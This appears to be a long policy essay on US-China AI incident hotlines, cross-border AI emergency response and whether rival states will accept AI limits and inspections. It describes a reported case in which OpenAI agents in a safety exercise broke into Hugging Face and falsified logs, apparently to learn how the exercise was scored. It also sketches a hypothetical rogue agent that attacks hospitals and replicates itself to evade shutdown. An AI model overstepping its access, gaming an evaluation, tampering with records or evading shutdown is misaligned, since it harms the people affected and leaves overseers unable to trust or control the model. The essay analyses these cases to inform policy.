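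### Who sends a notice, and how quickly?

Bessent and He, who lead the talks, are both responsible for economic policy. That suits negotiating, but an alert might arrive at three in the morning and concern a hacked water system. Triolo expects that each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A duty desk on each side could handle both kinds of alert if it had a list of events it must escalate immediately. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so each desk would need staff day and night.

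How soon a warning arrives depends heavily on when the deadline for sending it starts. Suppose a developer takes three days to notice that its agents have broken into a foreign network and another day to tell its government, which then spends two days checking the facts. If a 24-hour deadline for notifying the other government starts only after those checks, the warning can arrive a week after the break-in. Now suppose the developer must report within six hours of noticing, and its government must send a preliminary notice within another six. The warning then arrives within three and a half days, three of which are the time the developer took to notice. Better monitoring inside companies could shorten those three days, which faster diplomacy cannot do.

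A preliminary notice will sometimes be wrong, so it should separate what officials know from what they suspect and give a time for the next update.

A government that receives a warning must also be sure who sent it. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a phone call from a stranger is poor evidence of the sender's identity. The two governments could exchange secret cryptographic keys in person and use them to sign written messages. They could also send regular test messages to confirm that the link works. The equipment should not rely on the public internet, because the incident might disrupt it.

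A valid signature does not make the message true. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks there is a 30% chance that it got there by accident. The United States then sends a notice saying that it did. If Washington always sends such a notice after a real accident, and would also send a false one after half of its deliberate attacks, the chance that this was an accident rises to

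0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

If Washington would lie after only one attack in ten, the chance is about 81%. The same message is therefore much more credible from a government that has little to gain by lying or has been truthful before. A notice is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intruder than if it follows an accusation, because an attacker would seldom reveal its own operation early.

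Each government will want to withhold some details. A description of how the agents got in could help the receiver close the same gap, or use it against others. Information about the model could reveal how advanced a secret project is. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A first notice could leave out the method of entry and the model's design, and focus on which systems may be affected, whether the danger continues and what the receiver should do. The sender could include a cryptographic commitment to the relevant logs, so that if it later chose to share them, the receiver could check that they hadn't been changed since the notice.

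### Why companies have to report first

The developer's staff are usually the first to notice an AI incident, so a government may not be able to warn another until the company reports it. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then a shared threshold for when the governments notify each other.

No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require its signatories to notify a regulator either. The administration's AI task force, which is not a regulator, is working on ways for companies to report breaches and hacking.

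Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperating with China first if Washington moved slowly. The state could test reporting rules, but a report to state officials helps the channel between the two governments only if someone passes it to the federal government in time.

The Chinese government has much more power over its companies. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has called for safety tests, safeguards against loss of control and monitoring of AI systems' behaviour. The regulator and the state planning agency have also sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. However, China has no central authority for AI safety. Supervision is split among these two bodies, the industry and science ministries, and others. Many of the best technical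 experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want the internet regulator to define what companies must report.

The official who handles the channel might therefore not hear about an incident, for different reasons in each country. An American company might not tell the government because no federal rule requires it to. A Chinese company might report the incident to an agency that cannot assess it or is slow to inform other agencies.

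The American testing centre would also struggle to check what companies report. Lee and Hedlin put its yearly budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or government agency choose and pay the companies' auditors, so that developers do not select their own.

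A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and each one may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by punishing late or false reports more heavily than the incident itself, and by keeping early reports confidential.

### Hugging Face as a test case

The channel did not exist in July 2026, but the break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of incident it would have had to handle. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents got into the platform during a safety exercise the company was running, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an outside evaluator, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

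Two of the four triggers in the table would have required Washington to notify China of the break-in, regardless of who owned the platform. A rule limited to cross-border damage would have let Washington stay silent, because one American company's software had broken into another American company. But the break-in could have affected China too, since Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face and nobody could be certain at the start where the agents would stop.

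The best time for a first notice would have been soon after OpenAI realised that its agents were inside systems they had no permission to use. Waiting until investigators understood the agents' motives would have delayed it by weeks. With a six-hour limit for the company and another six for the government, a notice could have reached Beijing within half a day of OpenAI's discovery. It might have contained the following:

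- *What happened.* AI agents that an American developer was testing had gained unauthorised access to a platform for sharing AI models.
- *Who ordered it.* The US government had not, and it had no evidence that the developer intended it.
- *Current state.* Whether the developer had stopped all the agents, or was still looking for some.
- *Who might be affected.* Whether the agents had reached accounts or systems belonging to Chinese organisations, or that nobody yet knew.
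- *What was uncertain.* The agents' aim and the full extent of their access, since they had tampered with records.
- *Next message.* A fixed time, even if there was nothing new to report.

The notice would not need to describe how the agents got in. If Chinese systems had been at risk from the same weakness, Washington could have sent separate instructions for fixing it.

The falsified logs are the most awkward part of the case because a government that relied on them might have given Beijing a false reassurance. Beijing would then have had less reason to trust that government's next notice. Officials would have needed records the agents could not access, such as those kept by Hugging Face.

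A notice would have mattered far more if the target had been Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The falsified logs would have looked like a skilled attacker's work, and an American denial a week later would have sounded like an excuse.

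### Symbol or habit?

The agreement is not binding. It has no provisions for enforcement or verification, and either side can ignore the channel when using it would be embarrassing. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would be easy to achieve, but he doubted that it would do much to reduce competition and wondered whether the two sides would use it effectively. War on the Rocks also warns that talks can become an end in themselves and distract from their practical purpose.

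The rivalry has not eased since the talks began. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

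Supporters answer that a warning line is meant for rivals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to build strategic trust first. China went ahead with the September talks soon after the accusations about distillation, which suggests that the governments can partly separate accidents from competition. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

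The American-Soviet record gives this argument some support. Washington and Moscow began with a hotline for leaders, added centres with permanent staff 24 years later, and extended the arrangements to cyber incidents 26 years after that. The rivals did build on a simple arrangement, but at that pace an AI channel agreed in 2026 would not get permanent staff until 2050. This record also leaves out lines that officials set up and forgot. The 1998 telephone link between Washington and Beijing was not a dependable crisis system in 1999, and still was not in 2023.

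Frequent use probably matters more than the channel's age. The navies met every year and the nuclear centres handled routine notices, whereas officials get no practice with a line they save for catastrophes. The United States and China could start with monthly test messages and joint reviews of incidents that are already public, including the one at Hugging Face. They would soon learn whether they classify the same event the same way, without having to reveal secrets.

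The negotiators also have to decide how much else to cover. People close to the Chinese side want consequences for failing to send a required notice, and a wider discussion that includes other countries. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the governments talk next about what developers must do before releasing a system. These subjects deserve attention, but penalties would require a way to prove that a government knew about an incident and did not report it. The governments can each appoint a duty officer and send a first test message before settling that question.

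## How would many states respond to an AI emergency together?

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would do little to help if an AI system harmed people in three countries while running on computers in two others. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to such an incident, and that countries have no standard procedure for reporting one. Governments do have procedures for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and many proposals for AI borrow from them.

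### The stages of an emergency

| Stage | Who could act today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is wrong | Victims, AI companies, cloud providers | Routine monitoring and a duty to pass on early signs |
| Classification: judging what it is and how serious | Each government, by its own rules | A shared definition and scale |
| Notification: telling other governments | Diplomats and national cyber emergency teams | A deadline and a list of contacts for AI |
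| Attribution: finding who or what is responsible | Police, intelligence services, developers | Quick access to records held abroad |
| Containment: stopping the system | Companies that run the model or own the servers, and their governments | A way to act in several countries at the same moment |
| Recovery: restoring services | Hospitals, utilities and their suppliers | Promised help for countries with few experts |
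| Review: learning from the event | Companies, national investigators, the UN's scientific panel | An investigator with access in every country involved |

These stages overlap in practice. Attribution can take months, so governments usually have to contain a system before they know who is behind it.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. The experts thought AI incidents come to light too late, mostly through journalists, social media and lawsuits, and that many organisations have never tested their response plans. AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge but cannot give companies orders, and the regulators with that power often lack the knowledge.

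National cyber emergency teams are the closest thing to a working network for responding to an AI emergency. The global association FIRST links these teams, and APCERT gives those in Asia and the Pacific a trusted set of contacts. A team that traces an attack to a foreign server can ask its counterpart there to have the server switched off. The counterpart can refuse, and it may have no legal power over the company that owns the server.

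### How states report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and give the World Health Organization (WHO) the central role. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other outbreaks, officials answer questions about severity and spread. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 to notify WHO.

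WHO can also gather information from news outlets and other sources, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a government has 24 hours to respond when WHO asks about such a report. A government therefore cannot keep WHO from taking up an outbreak just by not reporting it.

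The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out how governments amended the rules in 2024. WHO generally doesn't share early notices with other countries until it declares an emergency, which makes reporting less risky. But if a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great, WHO should now tell other governments what it knows. Before the amendments, WHO could choose whether to do so.

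WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. If the affected government disagrees, they have 48 hours to reach a consensus. If they don't, the Director-General consults a committee of experts and then decides. The government can put its case to the committee but cannot delay the meeting. A declaration allows WHO to issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but governments don't have to follow them.

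Outbreak reporting has become faster. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the first SARS cases appeared in mid-November 2002, but WHO received its first report only on 10 February 2003. It credits China with informing WHO of the new coronavirus within a week of identifying the first cases in Wuhan. WHO's staff had already found a public notice on a Wuhan website and asked about it, so WHO's power to use unofficial sources mattered.

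The response to COVID-19 was much worse than the warning. When the WHO Director-General declared an emergency at the end of January 2020, only six countries or regions outside mainland China had reported more than ten cases. Most of the world paid little attention until mid-March.

*A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* recalls that critics accused WHO of causing needless fear by declaring swine flu an emergency in 2009, and that several member states ignored its recommendations. Reviews of the 2014 Ebola epidemic found that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of its 11,000 deaths. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help should count for more in deciding whether to declare an emergency. The same would apply to AI,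 since a country with few specialists could lose control of an incident that a richer country could handle.

Some governments may also choose not to report an emergency. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of the officials responsible for notifying WHO said they had at some point decided not to, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, because people are reluctant to admit this. The decision is not always theirs, since in Britain the health ministry must approve a notice before it goes out, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

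### How states report nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 secret, as Harack and colleagues note. Five months later, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Only three states needed to accept it for it to take effect, so it was in force within 31 days. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

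A state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and any country the accident may physically affect. It must then promptly send what it knows about the release, the weather and the protective measures, and update this information regularly. The state can report before it understands the accident, because the convention requires the "assumed or established cause". Each party must have a contact point that is available at all times.

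However, the duty applies only if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety, and the state that had the accident makes that judgement first. The convention's list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons, and states can choose whether to report accidents the convention does not cover. The IAEA passes on notices but has no power under the convention to declare an emergency over a government's objection.

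The system for reporting nuclear accidents works best when a government wants to report. Japan began informing the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which French investigators traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government reported one. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have required a notice.

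### What would an AI version have to change?

A nuclear accident happens in one place, whereas the victims of an AI agent, the servers it runs on and the company that trained it may all be in different countries. Each country's government might have part of the evidence, so each would need a duty to share it. Other countries are also less likely to detect an AI incident on their own. Radiation detectors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident, but a hospital whose computers fail cannot easily tell an AI agent from an ordinary hacker. A duty to notify would come too late if it began only after investigators had proved that AI was involved.

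The health deadlines are also too slow. A government may take up to 72 hours to notify WHO after it receives an urgent report, and a dispute with the Director-General could add another 48. Five days could therefore pass before the Director-General has to consult the expert committee. An AI agent could copy itself to new servers many times in that period.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common classification of AI risks, modelled on the international scale for nuclear events. The scale would help governments explain an incident to the public, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to act. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7, the highest.

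An AI version would also need someone to declare an emergency. Experience with COVID-19 suggests that a declaration achieves little unless governments have already agreed how they will respond.

### Reporting rules for AI

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that researchers can compare records from different countries. The framework is voluntary and better suited to learning from past incidents than to raising an alarm. The Future Society's report recommends guidance on applying it, along with secure channels for incidents that affect several countries.

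The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose models are already expected to report such incidents. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer has two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. The report goes to European authorities, and the code does not require the developer to warn governments elsewhere.

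In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise EU and Californian rules for mostly waiting until harm has occurred. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. They propose alerting other countries at once when a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, when its weights leak, or when its developer loses control of it, even if no harm has occurred yet. They took the idea from the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report.

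The researchers then applied eight criteria to ten incidents. By these criteria, five needed international coordination, two needed an alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, needed no international response. The researchers sorted the incidents themselves, so other people might apply the criteria differently.

Their set also counts related incidents together, as EU rules for financial firms already require. Otherwise, if an attack on hospitals caused minor outages in ten countries, each outage could fall below the national threshold even though the attack as a whole was serious.

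### What have governments practised?

The most relevant exercise took place in Dalian, China, on 24 August 2026, alongside a meeting of officials from APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that about forty people from a dozen economies took part, including officials, business people and academics. They worked in two groups over three rounds to respond to an AI-related disruption to regional shipping. In the scenario, the disruption came from the combined effects of AI systems that had each done what their operators wanted, not from an attack.

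After each round, the participants rated their concern, the economic damage and how well they understood the cause. Concern and estimated damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that a plan that starts only after someone has confirmed the cause will start too late. But the organisers controlled how quickly the clues arrived, so the exercise cannot show how long a real diagnosis would take. The participants had no agreed channel for cooperating across borders, so they cooperated late and had to improvise. Both groups asked for a channel connecting technical staff with trade officials.

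*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes separate exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The second round added an equally capable model that anyone could download, which removed the government's leverage over the developer. Without agreed thresholds for a crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they faced one. They depended on the developer's account of the risks and found international negotiations too slow. They also had to consider whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

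Larger exercises have focused on conventional cyberattacks. NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 involved about 1,800 people from 34 countries over seven days, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Each team defended a digital version of its own country. Ireland's included staff from the health service and the electricity company, and every team had lawyers to advise on international cooperation. Although these are the people who would respond to an attack, the newspaper found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise. The exercises in Dalian and Europe did cover AI, but mostly through discussion.

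In October 2026, the G7's finance ministers agreed to simulate attacks on the financial system that use frontier AI, according to The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that AI companies are also rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks power, water or communications.

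### Plans for an international response

National plans for AI emergencies have come before joint ones. China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and The Strategist calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at that level. A Chinese standards committee followed in September with a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

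Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) proposes a regional AI crisis network that would extend the links between cyber emergency teams. It could start quickly because these teams are already in contact. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), suggests negotiating treaties in advance so that governments can adopt them in a crisis. International organisations could write their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. The UN's digital office might do so for cross-border incidents, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, for market shocks caused by AI. These procedures would settle who contacts whom, but neither body could order a country to switch off a server.

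Harack and colleagues consider a more ambitious system that would detect dangerous computations, help stop them and alert governments. They rate it only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work, mainly because an enemy could misuse the power to shut systems down. Giving governments a veto would reduce that danger, but they might then block almost every use, as often happens in the UN Security Council. Harack and colleagues stress that thinking about such systems is at an early stage.

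### Hospitals in three countries, servers in two others

Suppose an AI agent breaks into hospital networks in Germany, Kenya and Japan. It runs on 40 servers rented under false names, 20 in Brazil and 20 in Malaysia. Nobody knows who started it or whether anyone still controls it. Anyone can download its model, so no developer can switch it off remotely.

| Hour | What happens | Decision to make | Does another state have to agree? |
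|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drug and laboratory records fail in German hospitals | Disconnect networks and work on paper | No |
| 3 | Hospitals in Kenya and Japan report similar failures | Call in national cyber emergency teams | No |
| 6 | The German team traces the commands to Brazil and Malaysia | Share the technical details abroad | No |
| 7 | The three victims ask for help | Preserve the servers' records and shut them down | Yes, Brazil and Malaysia |
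| 10 | Brazil is ready to act, but Malaysia needs a court order | Shut down half the servers now, or wait | Yes, Brazil |
| 16 | Malaysia has its court order | Shut down the remaining servers | Yes, Malaysia |
| 24 | Records show that the rent came from a bank in a sixth country | Obtain the bank's records | Yes, the sixth country |
| 48 | Kenya needs more specialists | Send in a foreign team | Yes, Kenya |
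| Weeks later | Investigators compare evidence | Publish a joint report | Yes, every state that supplies evidence |

None of the AI reporting rules described above would have required anyone to warn Brazil or Malaysia on the first day. The developer might not know that its model was involved, and if the hospitals recovered, the disruption might not count as irreversible.

The hardest decision, at hour 10, is whether Brazil should shut down its servers immediately or wait six hours for Malaysia. Suppose the agent starts a new copy somewhere else every half hour once it loses some servers. If Brazil acts immediately, the copies in Malaysia have time to start 12 more. If Brazil waits, the two countries can shut down all 40 servers together, but the hospitals face another six hours of interference. The German, Kenyan and Japanese governments might disagree about which is better, and none of them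 can decide for Brazil.

Waiting also works only if investigators have found every server. If they had an independent 98% chance of finding each of the 40 servers, they would have about a 45% chance of finding them all.

If Malaysia refused to help, the three victims could block traffic from the Malaysian servers at their own networks, but the agent might switch to servers elsewhere. They could also break into the Malaysian servers and stop the agent themselves. This would look like a foreign cyberattack to Malaysian officials, and it might damage other customers' systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) concludes that no country could manage a major incident of this kind without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

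Governments could reduce the delay by giving limited consent in advance. For example, they could allow hosting companies to isolate a server within an hour if two national cyber emergency teams confirmed that it was attacking a hospital. The company would keep the server's records for investigators, and its government could reverse the decision. This would give foreign governments far less power than a general off switch for AI systems, so countries might accept it more readily.

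If the bank records pointed to a rival government, states would need a way to question it. The United States and China could use their planned channel if the records pointed to one of them, but Germany, Kenya and Japan have no part in it. They would have to ask through ordinary diplomacy while their own publics demanded to know who was responsible.

A joint review would depend on evidence from all six countries, and each could withhold its share. Aviation offers a useful precedent because its investigators look for the causes of accidents and near misses without assigning blame. Brazil and Malaysia might hand over their records more readily under a similar no-blame rule, although prosecutors would still want to find whoever rented the servers.

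## Will rival states accept limits and inspections?

A treaty with limits and inspections would require a government to give up much more control than it does when it helps in an emergency, and perhaps for decades rather than days or weeks. By early December 2026, no country had accepted an international limit on the models it may train or agreed to let foreign inspectors check what its data centres compute.

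### What governments say and what they have done

The table compares official statements with actions. President Trump's statements come from Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026), and President Xi's come from The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The other statements come from *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the appeal that Norway and Finland launched in September.

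| | Official words | Signed | Built at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | It "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI | Bletchley and New Delhi declarations; European convention, not ratified; incident channel with China | Voluntary accord with six companies |
| China | AI should be "always under human control", without "overstretching the national security concept" | Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations; WAICO agreement, ratified; incident channel with the US | Safety framework from the internet regulator |
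| EU | "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | The appeal; European convention, ratified | AI Act, with its main high-risk rules postponed |
| Middle powers such as Canada and Australia | Frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if badly managed | The appeal, which binds nobody | Safety institutes in several countries |
| Developing countries such as Kenya and South Africa | Oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI | The appeal; for many others, WAICO | Little capacity to test frontier models |

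American policy is less hands-off than Trump's speech suggests. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but rules out compulsory licences. The same month, the government halted the release of an Anthropic model, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The administration evidently accepts some control over frontier models, as long as it exercises that control itself.

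China's practice also differs from its words. According to The Korea Times, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

Leaders of 20 countries and the EU had signed the appeal when it was published. They want mandatory tests before companies deploy a model, and shared reports of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they did not ask for a slowdown. Kazakhstan signed after joining both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica, so a signature is weak evidence of which side a country would take in a dispute.

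### Calls for a slowdown

In 2026, the proposals to slow AI down came mostly from the people building it. In late July, staff of rival companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. More than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed it, and Fortune (2026) names the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

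Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his proposals: independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among leading developers, and more international cooperation. Anthropic promised to carry out the first proposal unilaterally, giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's.

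Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reported that Altman thought a deal between Trump and Xi would be easy to write, "like a one-page document". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that a more detailed plan had appeared in July. It recommended a deal among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

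The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea within days. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Trump told the head of Nvidia "the whole thing is a hoax". Elsewhere, he said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

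Amodei's other requests help explain the Chinese reaction. He wanted Washington to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. To Beijing, this looked like a request to slow down while losing access to hardware. Amodei had earlier argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped.

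### The case that limits are out of reach

A state in the lead has little reason to stop, and one close behind hopes to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks this describes the present rivalry. VOA reported him as saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

A simple calculation shows why this combination makes a deal difficult. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 1 in total, to be won by one side or shared, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1. Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race, while Beijing puts its own chance at 50%. If *r* is the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, the expected value of racing is

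0.8 × (1 − *r*) − *r* for Washington, and

0.5 × (1 − *r*) − *r* for Beijing.

An agreement can satisfy both governments only if these values add up to no more than 1, the total available to share. They add up to 1.3 − 3.3*r*, so the risk of catastrophe, *r*, has to be at least 9%. If each side would lose 10 instead of 1 in a catastrophe, a risk of 1.4% is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and they hold only if both governments see the same risk and could check that the other was complying.

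Estimates of the real risk fall on both sides of these thresholds. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade. A president who calls the danger a hoax puts the chance near zero, and with an estimate of zero, the two governments in the example would never agree.

Negotiators would also have to decide who gives up what. China has about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in the same Hindustan Times article. If both countries accepted the same ceiling, set at the largest training run China can manage, China would lose nothing at first and the United States would lose its advantage. If both cut their computing power by half, the ratio would remain seven to one and China would be agreeing to stay behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 tried the second approach, limiting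 the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses that treaty as a warning. It supports crisis channels and discussion of shared concerns, but argues that enforceable limits on American companies would help other countries catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because American companies would obey the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. This is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but their account of Chinese motives fits the record less well, since Chinese officials have shown little eagerness to draw the United States into a treaty on AI limits.

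Limits on frontier models would also affect civilian users such as hospitals and banks, whereas a navy could give up battleships without affecting either. War on the Rocks argues that great powers are reluctant to accept constraints because governments cannot tell how much military advantage they would be giving up. Arms control is also weak more generally. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

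An agreement between two countries might not contain the danger for long, either. Models with published weights would stay in circulation. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in three years. Many more governments and companies could then afford it, and the agreement would have to include all of them.

Even if an American president wanted a treaty, it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI interviewed arms control negotiators, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he considers a treaty a non-starter for this reason.

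### The case that rivals could agree

Supporters of an agreement start with dangers that the United States and China would both face, no matter which had the better AI models. An AI-assisted epidemic would reach both countries, and a criminal group could attack banks in both. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue*, which Bill of the newsletter Sinocism wrote with the help of an AI model, proposes limiting talks to such risks and leaving out the wider competition. Officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country.

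Official attitudes can also change quickly. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Six months later the two presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when it reversed course after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back. In May 2026 a Washington researcher said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, but by September the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue.

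Seth Center, who led the American delegation in 2024, sees changes on the Chinese side too. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, and China's leaders discuss them a little more openly, he said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He also thinks China's success with its own models has given it confidence. But he warned that Beijing might take advantage of American worries to sell its models around the world while saying little about their safety.

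Rival states have reached agreements after a scare before. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and years of large nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, less than ten months after the crisis. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty therefore supports limited optimism, since the rivals banned only the tests they could easily check without inspectors on their soil.

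The methods described earlier for checking computations without exposing secrets could make verification less burdensome and move more AI rules into the easy category, if they also work at full scale.

People with very different expectations agree that an accident might produce a deal. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted that the September summit would lead to concrete joint steps and thought these "might also need some accident or crisis". Harris expects that Trump would negotiate directly with Xi after an AI incident that killed many people, but says the technology to verify a Chinese halt does not exist today. If the two presidents ordered a halt tomorrow and began the crash verification programme that Harack and colleagues describe, they would still have to rely on intelligence and each other's word for about a year.

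Much of the disagreement arises because people have different agreements in mind. Pessimists have strong arguments against a treaty that caps development for decades, while most of the successes that optimists cite were narrow. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also expects something other than a single arms control treaty, and expects the process to take at least one to two years. Each government would first need an institution with enough expertise and authority to define dangerous thresholds with its counterpart.

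### Do chip controls help or hurt?

Washington could in principle offer to loosen its export controls in return for inspections. China is short of advanced chips, so it might accept inspections for the right to buy them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that the controls protect a lead in computing power that democracies need to shape the rules for AI.

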